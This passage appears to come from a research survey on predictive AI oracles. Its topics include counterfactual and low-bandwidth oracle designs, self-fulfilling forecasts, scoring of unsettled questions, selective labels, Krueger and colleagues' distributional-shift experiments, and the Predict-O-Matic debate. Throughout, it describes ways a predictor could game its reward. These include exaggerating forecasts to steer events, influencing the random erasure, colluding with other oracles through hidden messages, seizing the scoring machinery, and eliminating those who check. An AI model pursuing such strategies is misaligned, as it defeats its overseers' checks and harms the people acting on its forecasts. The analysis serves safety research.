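Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated their design with a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If investors and customers saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if they saw a prediction of 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 7.8. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased, so that nobody saw it.

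The network's mean squared error fell to zero when nobody read the prediction, but not when people did. The formula implies that the error for read predictions should level off at about 19, because every company would make 30% more than the network predicted. To be accurate after publication, a prediction would have to be 75% higher than the profit the company would have made if nobody had read it, or 10.5 for the company that would otherwise have made 6.

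The experiment shows that a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but it is a weak test of whether the design prevents manipulation. Profits were not random, so a published prediction could have been exactly right for every company, and exaggerating would not have improved the network's score. Armstrong and O'Rourke also did not report a comparison with a network trained on published predictions.

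### Choosing from a short list

Their second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that the developer considers safe. The list might contain only "yes" and "no". To allow a longer list, the developer could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

Such an oracle can't write a long, persuasive argument or hide a computer program in its answer. It can help with questions that have no clear right answer. For example, to choose among research projects, a developer could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The developer's judgement of "better" could be entirely subjective.

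But a short list of allowed answers doesn't prevent steering. Suppose the company-failure system may answer only 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and lenders read the answer. If it answers 70%, the risk becomes 68%, so the answer is almost exactly right, and its expected Brier score is −0.218. If it answers 90%, the risk becomes 76%, but the expected score improves to −0.202. The system therefore gets its best expected score by overstating the risk.

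Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely answer come true by giving it. But to tell these kinds of question apart, a developer has to know how people would react to each answer, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

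Several short answers can also add up to a long one. An oracle limited to five bits can send 32 possible messages, but two such oracles can together send 1,024, and two messages that are harmless separately might be dangerous when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half of the answer before running the second oracle. If nobody can check the first half separately, both oracles might get a higher reward by completing a dangerous message than by answering the question. A single oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could also spread a dangerous message across its answers, so each reward must depend on only one answer.

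Developers could use both designs. Erasure would remove the reward for steering, and the list would limit the damage from a harmful answer that the system gave by accident.

### The price of leaving answers unread

Nobody can use an answer that is scored. With a 1% chance of erasure, a developer who asks 1,000 questions a year gets about ten scored answers. Raising the chance to 10% gives about a hundred, but users then go without one answer in ten. Developers can reduce the problem by first training the system on past events, then using erased answers to keep it up to date. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that one erasure can cover many questions, whose scores are added together.

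Medical researchers face a similar trade-off when they retrain a risk model, because the old model's scores have already changed how doctors treat patients, as in the intensive-care example. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "holdout set" of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients as they ordinarily would, and researchers train the next model on the outcomes. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for this group.

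If the holdout set is too large, many patients miss the benefit of a score, and if it is too small, the next model works badly for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used published figures and synthetic data to estimate the best size for a model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a holdout set of 10,271, or less than 3%, and another gave 13,313. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the total harm can be kept to growing as the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the harm.

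Scoring a small fraction of answers can therefore be practical when there are many similar cases. It helps much less with one-off questions, such as whether a particular bank will fail this month. Scoring some questions also requires people to act without the answer. For example, a developer who asks whether a treatment will work can score an erased answer only if someone gives the treatment anyway and records the result.

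*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a variant that needs no real erasures, so no user has to go without an answer. The system learns a model of the world from its records, then uses the model to simulate a world in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would be most accurate in that simulated world and displays it in the real one.

The records contain no cases in which the screen was blank, so the system has to guess what would happen in one. Random erasures would supply the missing evidence, and Holtman treats them as a kind of exploration. Holtman also suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. If the lenders were reading a forecast of wheat prices, what happened to the company that week is fair evidence of what happens when they read nothing about the company. Fewer answers then have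 to be erased, but someone has to judge which questions were unrelated, and a forecast of wheat prices could matter a great deal to a company that owns bakeries.

### A forecast of a world without the forecast

The counterfactual oracle reports a 50% risk of failure, and when the lenders read this, the risk rises to 60%. The system no longer has an incentive to steer the outcome, but its answer still affects the outcome and is now wrong. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such a forecast describes the wrong world. The forecast assumes that people will never learn the answer, and anyone who has read it knows that this assumption is false.

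Sometimes the unread forecast is the useful one. People who ask about future dangers usually hope to prevent them, so they want warnings that will turn out to be wrong, as Holtman notes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat patients more intensively the higher the score, a score of 30% might prove accurate because it leads to milder treatment than the patient needs and leaves the risk at 30%. A score of 50% would lead to better treatment and prove too high. But a supplier deciding whether to sell to the failing company on credit needs to know that the risk is now 60%.

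Heitzig would keep the influence and remove the system's choice among self-fulfilling answers. The system would report a set of probabilities, C, from which readers could adopt any part, C′, and act on it. The right answer is the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that can result:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where f(C′) is the event's probability after the answer C′. The empty set counts as a part of C and stands for no answer at all, so C always includes the unread forecast. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists. If the answer has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

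If the system has to answer with an interval, then under a mild assumption the interval runs from the unread forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast, which a forecaster would reach by repeatedly correcting for readers' reactions. For the company, the system would report a risk of between 50% and 67%.

The range can leave out important possibilities or become too wide to be useful. Take the earlier bank, which has self-fulfilling forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose that the chance of a run is 30% with no forecast, and that depositors react to a range as they would to some single number inside it. Heitzig's rule gives a range of 10% to 30%, which leaves out the 90% forecast even though it would also be accurate if published. A second version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but its range of 10% to 90% gives depositors very little information. Both versions require the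 system to estimate how people would react to answers that nobody has ever given, and Heitzig leaves open how it should learn to do that.

### Leaks and other oracles

The case for erasure fails if an unread answer, or something closely tied to it, can still influence the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn developers not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Doing so would undo the erasure, just as asking again after a forecast is sealed would undo the sealing.

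A second copy of the system can almost entirely undo the effect of scoring only unread answers. Suppose two copies of the company-failure system each have their own 1% chance of erasure, and lenders who can't read one copy's answer act on the other's. When one copy's answer is erased, there is a 99% chance that the lenders have read the other's. The two copies' honest forecasts settle at about 66%, almost the same as an ordinary published forecast and well above the 50% that the design should produce. Neither copy can improve its own score by exaggerating. But a developer who compared versions of the shared system would find that one reporting 100% averaged −0.203 and the honest one −0.223, so choosing the version with the better score would favor steering.

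A single draw that erased both answers would solve this problem. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post that restates the design in machine learning terms, noted that this is harder to arrange between rival companies. If companies independently built such oracles to forecast share prices, the oracles might learn from one another's published answers.

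Very capable oracles might cooperate by each hiding in its answer the design of a program that, once someone built it, would give the other oracle the highest reward. Since each answer would help only the other oracle, only a system that treated its own choice as tied to the other's would have a reason to do this, as in the earlier example of the hedge fund's copy. A shared draw would remove the benefit, because nobody would read either answer when rewards were available. But an oracle might still suspect that there were other oracles outside the shared draw.

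A lone oracle could also have influence through the equipment that scores it. In the discussion of the same post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score and the oracle's output can affect that machine. One reply was that the risk seems much smaller if a simple program compares a stored answer with an independently recorded outcome. The post adds that a hostile government or AI might take control of the scoring, and an oracle that foresaw this could start giving answers that served the future controller. That danger is greater for questions that take years to settle.

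Answers that people do read can still affect later questions whose answers will be erased and scored. Another commenter imagined a training method that scrambles a model whenever it fails a question and otherwise leaves it alone. Models whose published answers made later questions easier would be among those that lasted longest. Someone replied that most methods in common use improve performance on each question separately, which removes this reward. The random draw also needs protection, because a system that could influence it might avoid being scored at all.

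## Can a predictor gain by preventing its forecast from being scored?

Sometimes nobody finds out whether a forecast was right. The failing company might merge with a rival on the third day, leaving no clear answer to whether it failed within the week, or a court might seal its accounts. A question whose outcome nobody observes or records is a *void question*. The developer still has to decide how to score the forecast, and leaving it out of the results is one such decision. If the predictor can influence whether a question becomes void, this decision creates a separate incentive.

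### The payoff of a void question

Suppose the predictor reports a 70% chance of failure and 70% is the true probability. If the question settles, the expected Brier score is −0.21. The developer might score a void question as 0 because nobody can check the forecast, but the predictor would then gain 0.21 on average by preventing settlement. If the developer instead assigned −0.25, the score that a report of 50% always receives, preventing settlement would lose the predictor 0.04 on average, so it would have an incentive to make sure the question settles.

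A payoff of −0.21 would be neutral for this question but not for most others. The table shows how much an honest predictor gains on average by voiding a question.

| True probability | Expected score if settled | Gain if void pays 0 | Gain if void pays −0.16 | Gain if void pays −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.09 |
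| 90% | −0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

No constant payoff for unscored forecasts can make a predictor indifferent to being scored on every question. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score for an honest forecast, G(p), is strictly convex, so it equals a given constant for at most two probabilities. Adding a constant to every settled score doesn't change this, because it has the same effect as subtracting that constant from the payoff.

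The developer might score a void question as −q(1 − q), the average score for a report of q if q is the true probability. An honest predictor would then expect to neither gain nor lose from a question being voided, but this rule rewards exaggeration. If one question in ten becomes void by chance, the best report for a 70% risk is 72.5%. A predictor that could void the question itself would report 100%, void it, and get a perfect score of zero.

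A predictor may still gain by waiting to void the question. A score of −0.25 for void questions discourages voiding at the start of the week, but by Friday it may be clear that the company will survive and that a report of 70% will score −0.49. Voiding the question only in such cases would raise the expected score from −0.21 to about −0.14. To remove this incentive for every possible report, a void question would have to score no more than −1, the worst possible score. The predictor would then gain 0.79 on average by making sure that the 70% question settled rather than being voided.

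### What training does with a missing score

Ordinary supervised learning needs a label for each update. A void question has no label, so it produces no update, and training doesn't reinforce whatever made it void.

Reinforcement learning often compares each score with an average. Suppose the average is −0.15 and a void question scores 0. That score is above average, so training makes the answer that led to it more likely. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, answers that people read also score 0, and a commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* asked why the developer wouldn't skip the update for them. Skipping the update has the same effect as giving a score of −0.15, because the answer is treated as neither better nor worse than average. An honest answer to the 70% question scores −0.21 on average, so training would still favor an answer that made the question void. Comparing several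 answers to the same question would largely solve this, since the average would then be close to −0.21.

A similar problem arises when developers train a new system on old records. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) consider systems that make choices, such as which advertisements to show, and record users' responses only to what they chose. A developer can estimate how well a new system would do by reweighting the old records by how likely the new system is to make the same choices. If losses are positive, a new system that never makes any of the recorded choices gets an estimated loss of zero, the best possible. Swaminathan and Joachims fix this by shifting the losses to lie between −1 and 0, which makes zero the worst possible estimate.

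Another approach is to define the predictor's goal as the score its forecast earns, whether or not anyone observes it, instead of counting a missing score as zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a framework in which the environment generates a reward and a separate "monitor" determines whether the learner observes it. Under this goal, a predictor that reported 70% for a company with sealed accounts still earned −0.09 or −0.49, although nobody knows which, so it gains nothing by hiding the outcome. But developers can train only on the rewards they observe, so they can't directly check whether the system learned this goal or learned to seek a good recorded score.

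### How forecasting platforms handle it

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two categories for questions it can't settle. A question is "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question wasn't written to cover them. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

Whether a predictor gains from having a question annulled depends on where zero lies on the scoring scale. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a Baseline score that gives 0 to a forecast of 50%. An 80% forecast earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, so a predictor who believes the probability is 80% expects to earn about 28. If the question is annulled and scores 0, the predictor loses those expected 28 points. Under a plain Brier score, a 0 would be a gain because it is the best possible score.

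Metaculus also has a Peer score, which compares each forecast with the other forecasts on the same question and adds up to zero across participants. Hudson's joint scoring rule has the same form. If all the forecasters know the same things and report honestly, each expects a score of zero. An annulled question also gives them zero, so annulment doesn't change their expected scores. But a better-informed forecaster would want the question settled, and one who had just noticed a mistake in their forecast would want it annulled.

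Some questions become void under only one of the possible outcomes. Metaculus warns that questions that can realistically end only in "yes" or annulment create a bias and bad incentives. A forecast of 99.9%, the highest the platform allows, can't score badly on such a question. Even when a forecaster has no influence, the forecast that scores best changes if one outcome is voided more often than the other. If a company has a 70% chance of failing, but half of all failures go unrecorded, the best forecast is about 54%, because that is the share of settled cases that are failures.

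Leaving days unscored can distort forecasts in a similar way. A question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can settle early only as "yes". If Metaculus averaged scores only over the days before settlement, forecasters could score well by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. The platform therefore assigns a score of zero to each day between early settlement and the planned closing date.

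### Influence over the erasure

The counterfactual oracle earns 0 whenever people read its answer, so its honesty depends on its having no influence over the erasure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give two versions of the score. The first is −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer, and the second adds F² to this. An unread answer can't change F, so the possible answers rank in the same order under both versions. But the oracle has opposite incentives about erasure. For the company that has a 50% risk of failure when lenders see no forecast, an honest unread answer scores −0.25 on average under the first version, so the oracle would do better if people always read its answers. Under the second version it scores 0.25 on average, so the oracle would do better if people never read them.

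The design would fail if the oracle could always prevent or always cause an erasure. An oracle that prevented every erasure would never be scored, so it would have no reason to be accurate. If it instead caused an erasure every time, it would answer honestly, but nobody could use the answers. A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* made this point about an all-knowing AI, which could bring about whichever outcome it preferred.

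If the developer builds the random draw carelessly, an oracle could influence it with much less than complete knowledge. For example, if the draw depends on the computer's clock, the oracle could influence it by taking slightly longer to answer. The developer could prevent this by making the draw in advance on a separate machine, but would have to keep the result hidden until the oracle had answered. Holtman's variant, which only simulates erasures, has no real draw to influence.

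### When nobody is left to check

In the extreme case, a predictor prevents its forecasts from being scored by removing everyone who could check them. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studied a related problem in AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its total future reward. The paper defined the agent's death as the point at which it stops observing and acting, and proved that this is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. A version of the agent that knows how its environment works avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can reverse them.

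The same reversal applies to a predictor that maximises its total Brier score, because it does best if the questions stop. Destroying the computer that calculates the scores would be enough, as would leaving nobody alive to ask questions. Adding a point for every answer would reverse the incentive but wouldn't protect people, because an automatic system could go on asking and scoring questions about an empty and very predictable world.

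All this assumes a predictor with enormous power and a goal that extends over its whole future. Martin and colleagues caution that no computer can run the agents in their theorems and that real systems may behave differently. Scoring each answer separately limits the gain from voiding a forecast to 0.25 under the Brier score, although even a small gain could motivate drastic action in a system that gave no weight to anything else.

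### Loans, bail and selective labels

More ordinary forecasts also determine whether anyone sees their outcomes. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives three examples. A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan, a court learns whether a defendant will reoffend before trial only if it grants release, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only if it hires them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict.

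*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes between decisions that change an outcome and decisions that prevent it from being observed. Intensive care lowers a patient's risk of death, but the doctors still see whether the patient survives. When a lender refuses a loan, it gets no repayment record.

Selective labels can make a forecast badly wrong even if the predictor gains nothing. Suppose 100 people with weak finances apply for loans, and 30 of them would default. A loan officer approves only 20, relying on interviews that don't appear in the data, and two of those 20 default. A model trained on the approved loans would estimate a 10% default rate for people with weak finances, when the true rate is 30%. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain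 everything the experts knew. For example, if the bank has never lent to a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no loans from which to estimate that group's default rate. They propose using the experts' judgement to fill some of the gaps where experts consistently agree.

Differences between decision-makers can also help, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. For example, suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 50, of whom five reoffend, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 reoffend. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then 11 of the 30 extra defendants reoffend, a rate of 37%. Neither judge's record shows whether the 20 defendants both would detain would reoffend if released.

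A bias of this kind becomes an incentive only if the predictor gets credit for the missing outcomes. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose forecast risk of default is above 20%, and refused applications score 0. For an applicant with a true risk of 15%, an honest forecast leads to a loan and an expected score of −0.13, while a forecast of 21% leads to a refusal and a score of 0. The predictor therefore gets its best total score by forecasting a risk above 20% for every applicant, so that the bank lends to nobody. If the bank adds 0.25 to the score on every loan, the incentive can reverse. For an applicant with a true risk of 25%, the predictor now scores better by reporting 20% so that the loan is approved.

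Supervised training on past loans rewards neither lie, but choosing between versions of the predictor by their scores can reward lying. Suppose half the applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 15% risk. An honest version leads the bank to lend to everyone, and its score averages about −0.09. A version that reports 25% for the second group leads the bank to refuse them, and its score averages about −0.05 on the remaining loans. A bank that compared the two versions by their scores on actual loans would keep the second, which makes it refuse good customers.

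### Checks, proxies and outside judges

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues consider a manager choosing between two developers, A and B. Experts forecast each developer's chance of finishing a project on time and earn money for improving the previous forecast, but the manager voids the forecasts for whoever isn't hired. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert who thinks A's chance is 70% earns nothing by saying so, because the manager still hires B. If the expert also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's forecast. Random checks can remove this incentive entirely, but they have a drawback.

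Their solution is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the choice that led to it. If A has a 10% chance of being hired, the manager multiplies scores for A by ten. The larger score offsets the smaller chance of earning it, so the expert can't gain by changing who gets hired. The bank would have to grant one in 20 of the loans it would otherwise refuse and multiply those scores by 20. The predictor's expected score for the applicant with a 15% risk would then be −0.13 whether or not the forecast led to a refusal.

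Chen and colleagues proved that strict incentives for honesty require every option to have some chance of being chosen, and that the possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad options at random, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. A bank can afford a few risky loans, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing, at random, defendants it considered dangerous.

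Scoring by a proxy replaces the missing outcome with other evidence. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends that the person settling an ambiguous question choose a probability, such as 75% "yes", instead of cancelling it. If the developer treats 0.75 as the outcome, a 70% forecast gets a Brier score of −0.0025, which gives the predictor a strong reason to make questions ambiguous. If the developer instead adds three quarters of the score for "yes" to one quarter of the score for "no", the forecast gets −0.19. This second method keeps honesty optimal and gives a void question the same expected score as a settled one, as long as the judge's probabilities are right on average and don't depend on the forecast.

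Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, include "surrogate" scoring rules, which use an observation in place of the outcome. For a refused loan, the observation might be whether the applicant repaid another bank. If this proxy, z, is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the developer can use the score

[0.9 S(q, z) − 0.1 S(q, 1 − z)] / 0.8,

which on average equals the ordinary score for the true outcome. The correction requires a known error rate, and a predictor that can influence the other bank can still steer the proxy.

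The last remedy is to have questions settled by someone the predictor can't influence. Metaculus reserves the final decision on its competition questions for itself. For some important questions it appoints a "Resolution Council" of one or more people with authority to choose the best-fitting answer, and if a data source disappears, its administrators try to find an equivalent. These rules make it harder to void a question by exploiting unclear wording or a missing source. They don't help when a forecast leads a bank to refuse a loan, because there is then no repayment or default to judge.

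## Would a predictor trained by gradient descent learn to steer events?

The incentives described so far concern which forecasts would score best. Gradient descent doesn't search for those forecasts directly. It starts with a network whose weights (its adjustable numbers) are close to random, and repeatedly changes them in whatever direction would have improved the network's latest scores. This process can miss a high-scoring strategy, and it can produce behaviour that the score never rewarded.

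Krueger and colleagues' distinction between present, revealed and pursued incentives matters here because a particular company-failure network may not pursue exaggeration even if its training method would eventually lead to it. The network may be too small, may have been trained on too few companies, or may have missed the strategy by chance. Honest behaviour in one network is therefore weak evidence about the method that trained it, since the same method might produce steering in a larger network.

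To get around this difficulty, Krueger and colleagues built tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals. In each task, the learner can improve its score either in the intended way or by changing its own future data. They call the second *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a learning system's data caused by its own outputs. Such a shift isn't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions, for example, is meant to prevent crashes it predicts. The tests check whether a learner causes a shift to improve its score when its designers don't want it to.

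### Predicting two random numbers

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers at every step, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers are random and average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average penalty of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts 0.6 for the second number adds 0.36 to its penalty through inaccuracy, but it makes no error on the first number, so its average penalty is 1.36.

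The predictor trained by plain gradient descent didn't learn to make false predictions to reduce its later errors. Gradient descent moves each prediction towards the number that followed, which on average means towards zero. A false prediction reduces the error on the other number one step later, but the calculation doesn't connect that reduction to the earlier prediction.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which developers use to tune a training run by training many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the size of each update. A learner that happens to predict 0.6 has an average penalty of 1.36, compared with 2 for its rivals, so the method tends to copy it. In large populations, learners often ended up making the false prediction, although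 gradient descent was still pushing each of them towards zero and the penalty formula hadn't changed.

### Cooperating with a future self

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step depends on that action and its current one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
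|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always raises the learner's reward by half a point at the current step and lowers it by a full point at the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only its current reward, so they wanted it to defect. A learner that cooperates gives up some reward now for better conditions later, as a predictor would if it gave a poor forecast today to make tomorrow's questions easier.

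A basic policy-gradient method learned to defect, as intended. When population-based training was added, learners often cooperated. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner, and with shorter intervals between copying, which give population-based training more chances to copy that learner.

One explanation is that population-based training compares learners over several steps, so a cooperating learner benefits from its own earlier cooperation. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over the last few steps. Cooperation appeared only when that total covered more than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Their explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated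 just before, so it gets the benefit of that earlier cooperation, and the method treats this benefit as a result of its present behaviour.

To see whether such a correlation could be enough by itself, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. They used no outer loop and counted only the current reward. In 10 of 30 runs the learner still cooperated most of the time, and it kept doing so in runs of 50,000 steps. This is probably because the first defection after a spell of cooperation earns 0.5 but each further one earns −0.5, so defection starts to look worse soon after the learner begins to rely on it. These failures occurred only with a hand-picked start, in which the learner had one invented memory of a defection that went badly and its first step followed cooperation. Without that start, the learner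 always defected. Ignoring future rewards was therefore a good but imperfect safeguard in this test.

In both tests, the learner's output affects a later step. But a forecast that frightens a company's lenders changes the outcome that determines its own score, so counting only the current reward doesn't prevent manipulation. The same policy-gradient method that defected in the prisoner's dilemma would learn to exaggerate the company's risk, for the reasons given in the comparison of update rules. Supervised learning avoids both problems because it treats the outcome as fixed.

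### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. It runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, so the conditions one learner creates affect a different learner.

In the number-prediction test, a learner that predicts 0.6 leaves behind an environment in which the first number is easy to predict. If it moves to an environment that an honest learner has just left, its average penalty is 2.36, while the honest learner that takes its place has an average penalty of only 1. When learners swap environments in this way, steering helps competitors, and population-based training removes it.

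This brought unwanted behaviour close to the level of plain training in both tests, and it stopped the Q-learner from settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten compared after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a third experiment, which simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click, and the top article on the page is drawn from those predictions. Users become more interested in the topic they see there, and how often they visit depends on how much the article interested them. The network can therefore become more accurate by predicting better, by changing what people like, or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

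Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selects between networks, and 20 without it. With it, accuracy improved sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The audience typically consisted of a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Plain gradient descent also changed the users, because every recommendation does in this simulation, so the experiment measures how much more they change when selection is added.

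The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, networks under selection changed users less than the others. Krueger and colleagues concluded that only relatively strong predictors can exploit the incentive, which would be worrying if it held for larger systems. But an audience of one type is also easier to predict, so some networks may have been accurate because the users had changed. The pattern also depended on the types of user being about equally common at the start and on the audience changing faster than people's interests.

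Context swapping made little difference to these changes, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the news service diverge and predictions that are good for one audience may be bad for another. A developer who rotated versions of the company-failure system between groups of companies would face the same difficulty once the groups had come to differ in their lenders and habits.

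### The Predict-O-Matic debate

None of these learners could have understood that its outputs had effects; the one in the supervised test consisted of two adjustable numbers. A large model trained on human writing could learn a lot about how people react to forecasts, and in 2019 several AI safety researchers debated whether it would use that knowledge. The debate started with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story by Abram Demski about a machine, trained by something like gradient descent, that answers questions about the future and may produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

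John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine wouldn't look for self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He thought current learning algorithms treat information about themselves like any other information. The machine's model of the world might include a box on a desk that makes accurate predictions, but nothing would mark that box as the machine itself. If the machine tried to simulate the box in detail, it would have to simulate the box simulating itself, and so on without end, which would make the machine useless but not necessarily dangerous.

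Maxwell also pointed out that a model can't use its answer as an input before it has produced one. He gave the example of a stock analyst who plans to write that a company's shares are overvalued and will stay overvalued for a month. The analyst realises that publishing the column would make investors sell, which would make the claim false, and so looks for a column that would still be right after publication. Maxwell saw no reason for ordinary prediction to include this extra step.

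Evan Hubinger, later lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, disagreed in the comments. If a model's training data contain enough information about the model that it has to predict its own predictions, it holds the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its description of that machinery. A model that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, and training tends to favour simpler models. Hubinger thought this would amount to the sense of self that Maxwell considered unlikely.

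Maxwell replied that a model could be good at predicting its own outputs without recognising them as its own, and the two didn't reach agreement. Hubinger's argument depends on the training data describing the model, or something very like it. That was a stronger assumption in 2019 than it is now, because people have since written a great deal about language models and how they answer questions. Even if Hubinger was right, self-knowledge would make steering possible but wouldn't give the model a reason to do it. The model could recognise its own forecast, know what lenders would do with it, and still report the most accurate figure it could find.

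In another exchange in the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden argued that forecasts that took their own effects into account would come true more often, so training would favour a model that sometimes made them. Finnveden was imagining a model trained on events that its predictions could affect, while Maxwell was imagining one trained on a fixed set of past events. Finnveden agreed that a model trained on past events and then frozen probably wouldn't behave this way. Maxwell agreed that training on live events sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden added that people might set up live training and believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

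Finnveden also noticed that the argument for self-fulfilling forecasts is less clear for gradient descent, which calculates each change as though the data would stay the same. The argument is clearest for a method that tries changes until something works. Krueger and colleagues' results fit this well, since gradient descent did not lead learners to steer but copying the best-scoring learners did.

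### Steering by mistake

Steven Byrnes describes how a model might manipulate people even if training never rewarded it for doing so. In *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, he imagines asking a system to name a promising material for solar cells and then giving it journal articles about whatever it names. If the system is choosing between pyrite and hematite, and articles on pyrite tend to be strange and confusing, it may name hematite because the articles that follow will be easier to predict.

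A commenter called interstice objected that this depends on how developers get an answer out of the model. Suppose the model assigns 60% to "pyrite", spread equally over a hundred possible articles, and 40% to "hematite", all on one article. Each pyrite article then has a probability of 0.6%, against 40% for the hematite article. A program that searches for the most likely complete continuation will answer "hematite", while one that draws the next word according to its probability will answer "pyrite" six times out of ten. Developers can therefore add steering after training by searching over long continuations, even if the model itself has no tendency to steer.

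In Byrnes's other example, a system filling in a sentence about a new European law might instead write that it is trapped in a GPU, the chip it runs on, and will suffer unless someone feeds it zeros. If anyone obeyed, its next inputs would be very easy to predict. Interstice answered that gradient descent would discourage this. The actual sentence is about the law, so the update makes those words more likely and the plea less likely. Any zeros that came later would not affect that update.

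Byrnes accepted that training wouldn't reward the plea as such, but thought it might still arise from abilities that training does reward. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of passage it is in, and that involves expectations about many later words. Similarly, someone who predicts the next image on television by realising that a commercial break is starting has also predicted the next few minutes. Suppose the model assigns a high probability to some answer and a low probability to a certain consequence, then infers that the answer would cause the consequence. It should raise its probability for the consequence. If it lowers its probability for the answer instead, it has chosen its output partly because of what the output would bring about.

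People often make this mistake. But for a predictor to steer events systematically, the mistake would have to survive training that penalises it whenever it makes a prediction worse, and Byrnes later came to doubt that it would. The mistake also favours whatever the model treats as normal, so it wouldn't consistently steer events towards a high score.

Another commenter doubted that looking ahead in this way would help a model trained only to predict the next word, since imagining the future gives it no new information. A model trained to fill gaps anywhere in a text might benefit, because it could check a guess for the gap against what it knows about how such passages end.

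Byrnes's earlier post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, gives a more hopeful reason to expect honest predictors. Reinforcement learning improves both a model of the world and an output that acts on it, whereas training a system to predict missing parts of files produces roughly a model of the world alone. In the discussion of *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes described a safe model in which every step of the computation would happen for reasons unrelated to its expected effects on the real world. He was much more confident that such a model would be safe than that training would produce one.

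### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a motive

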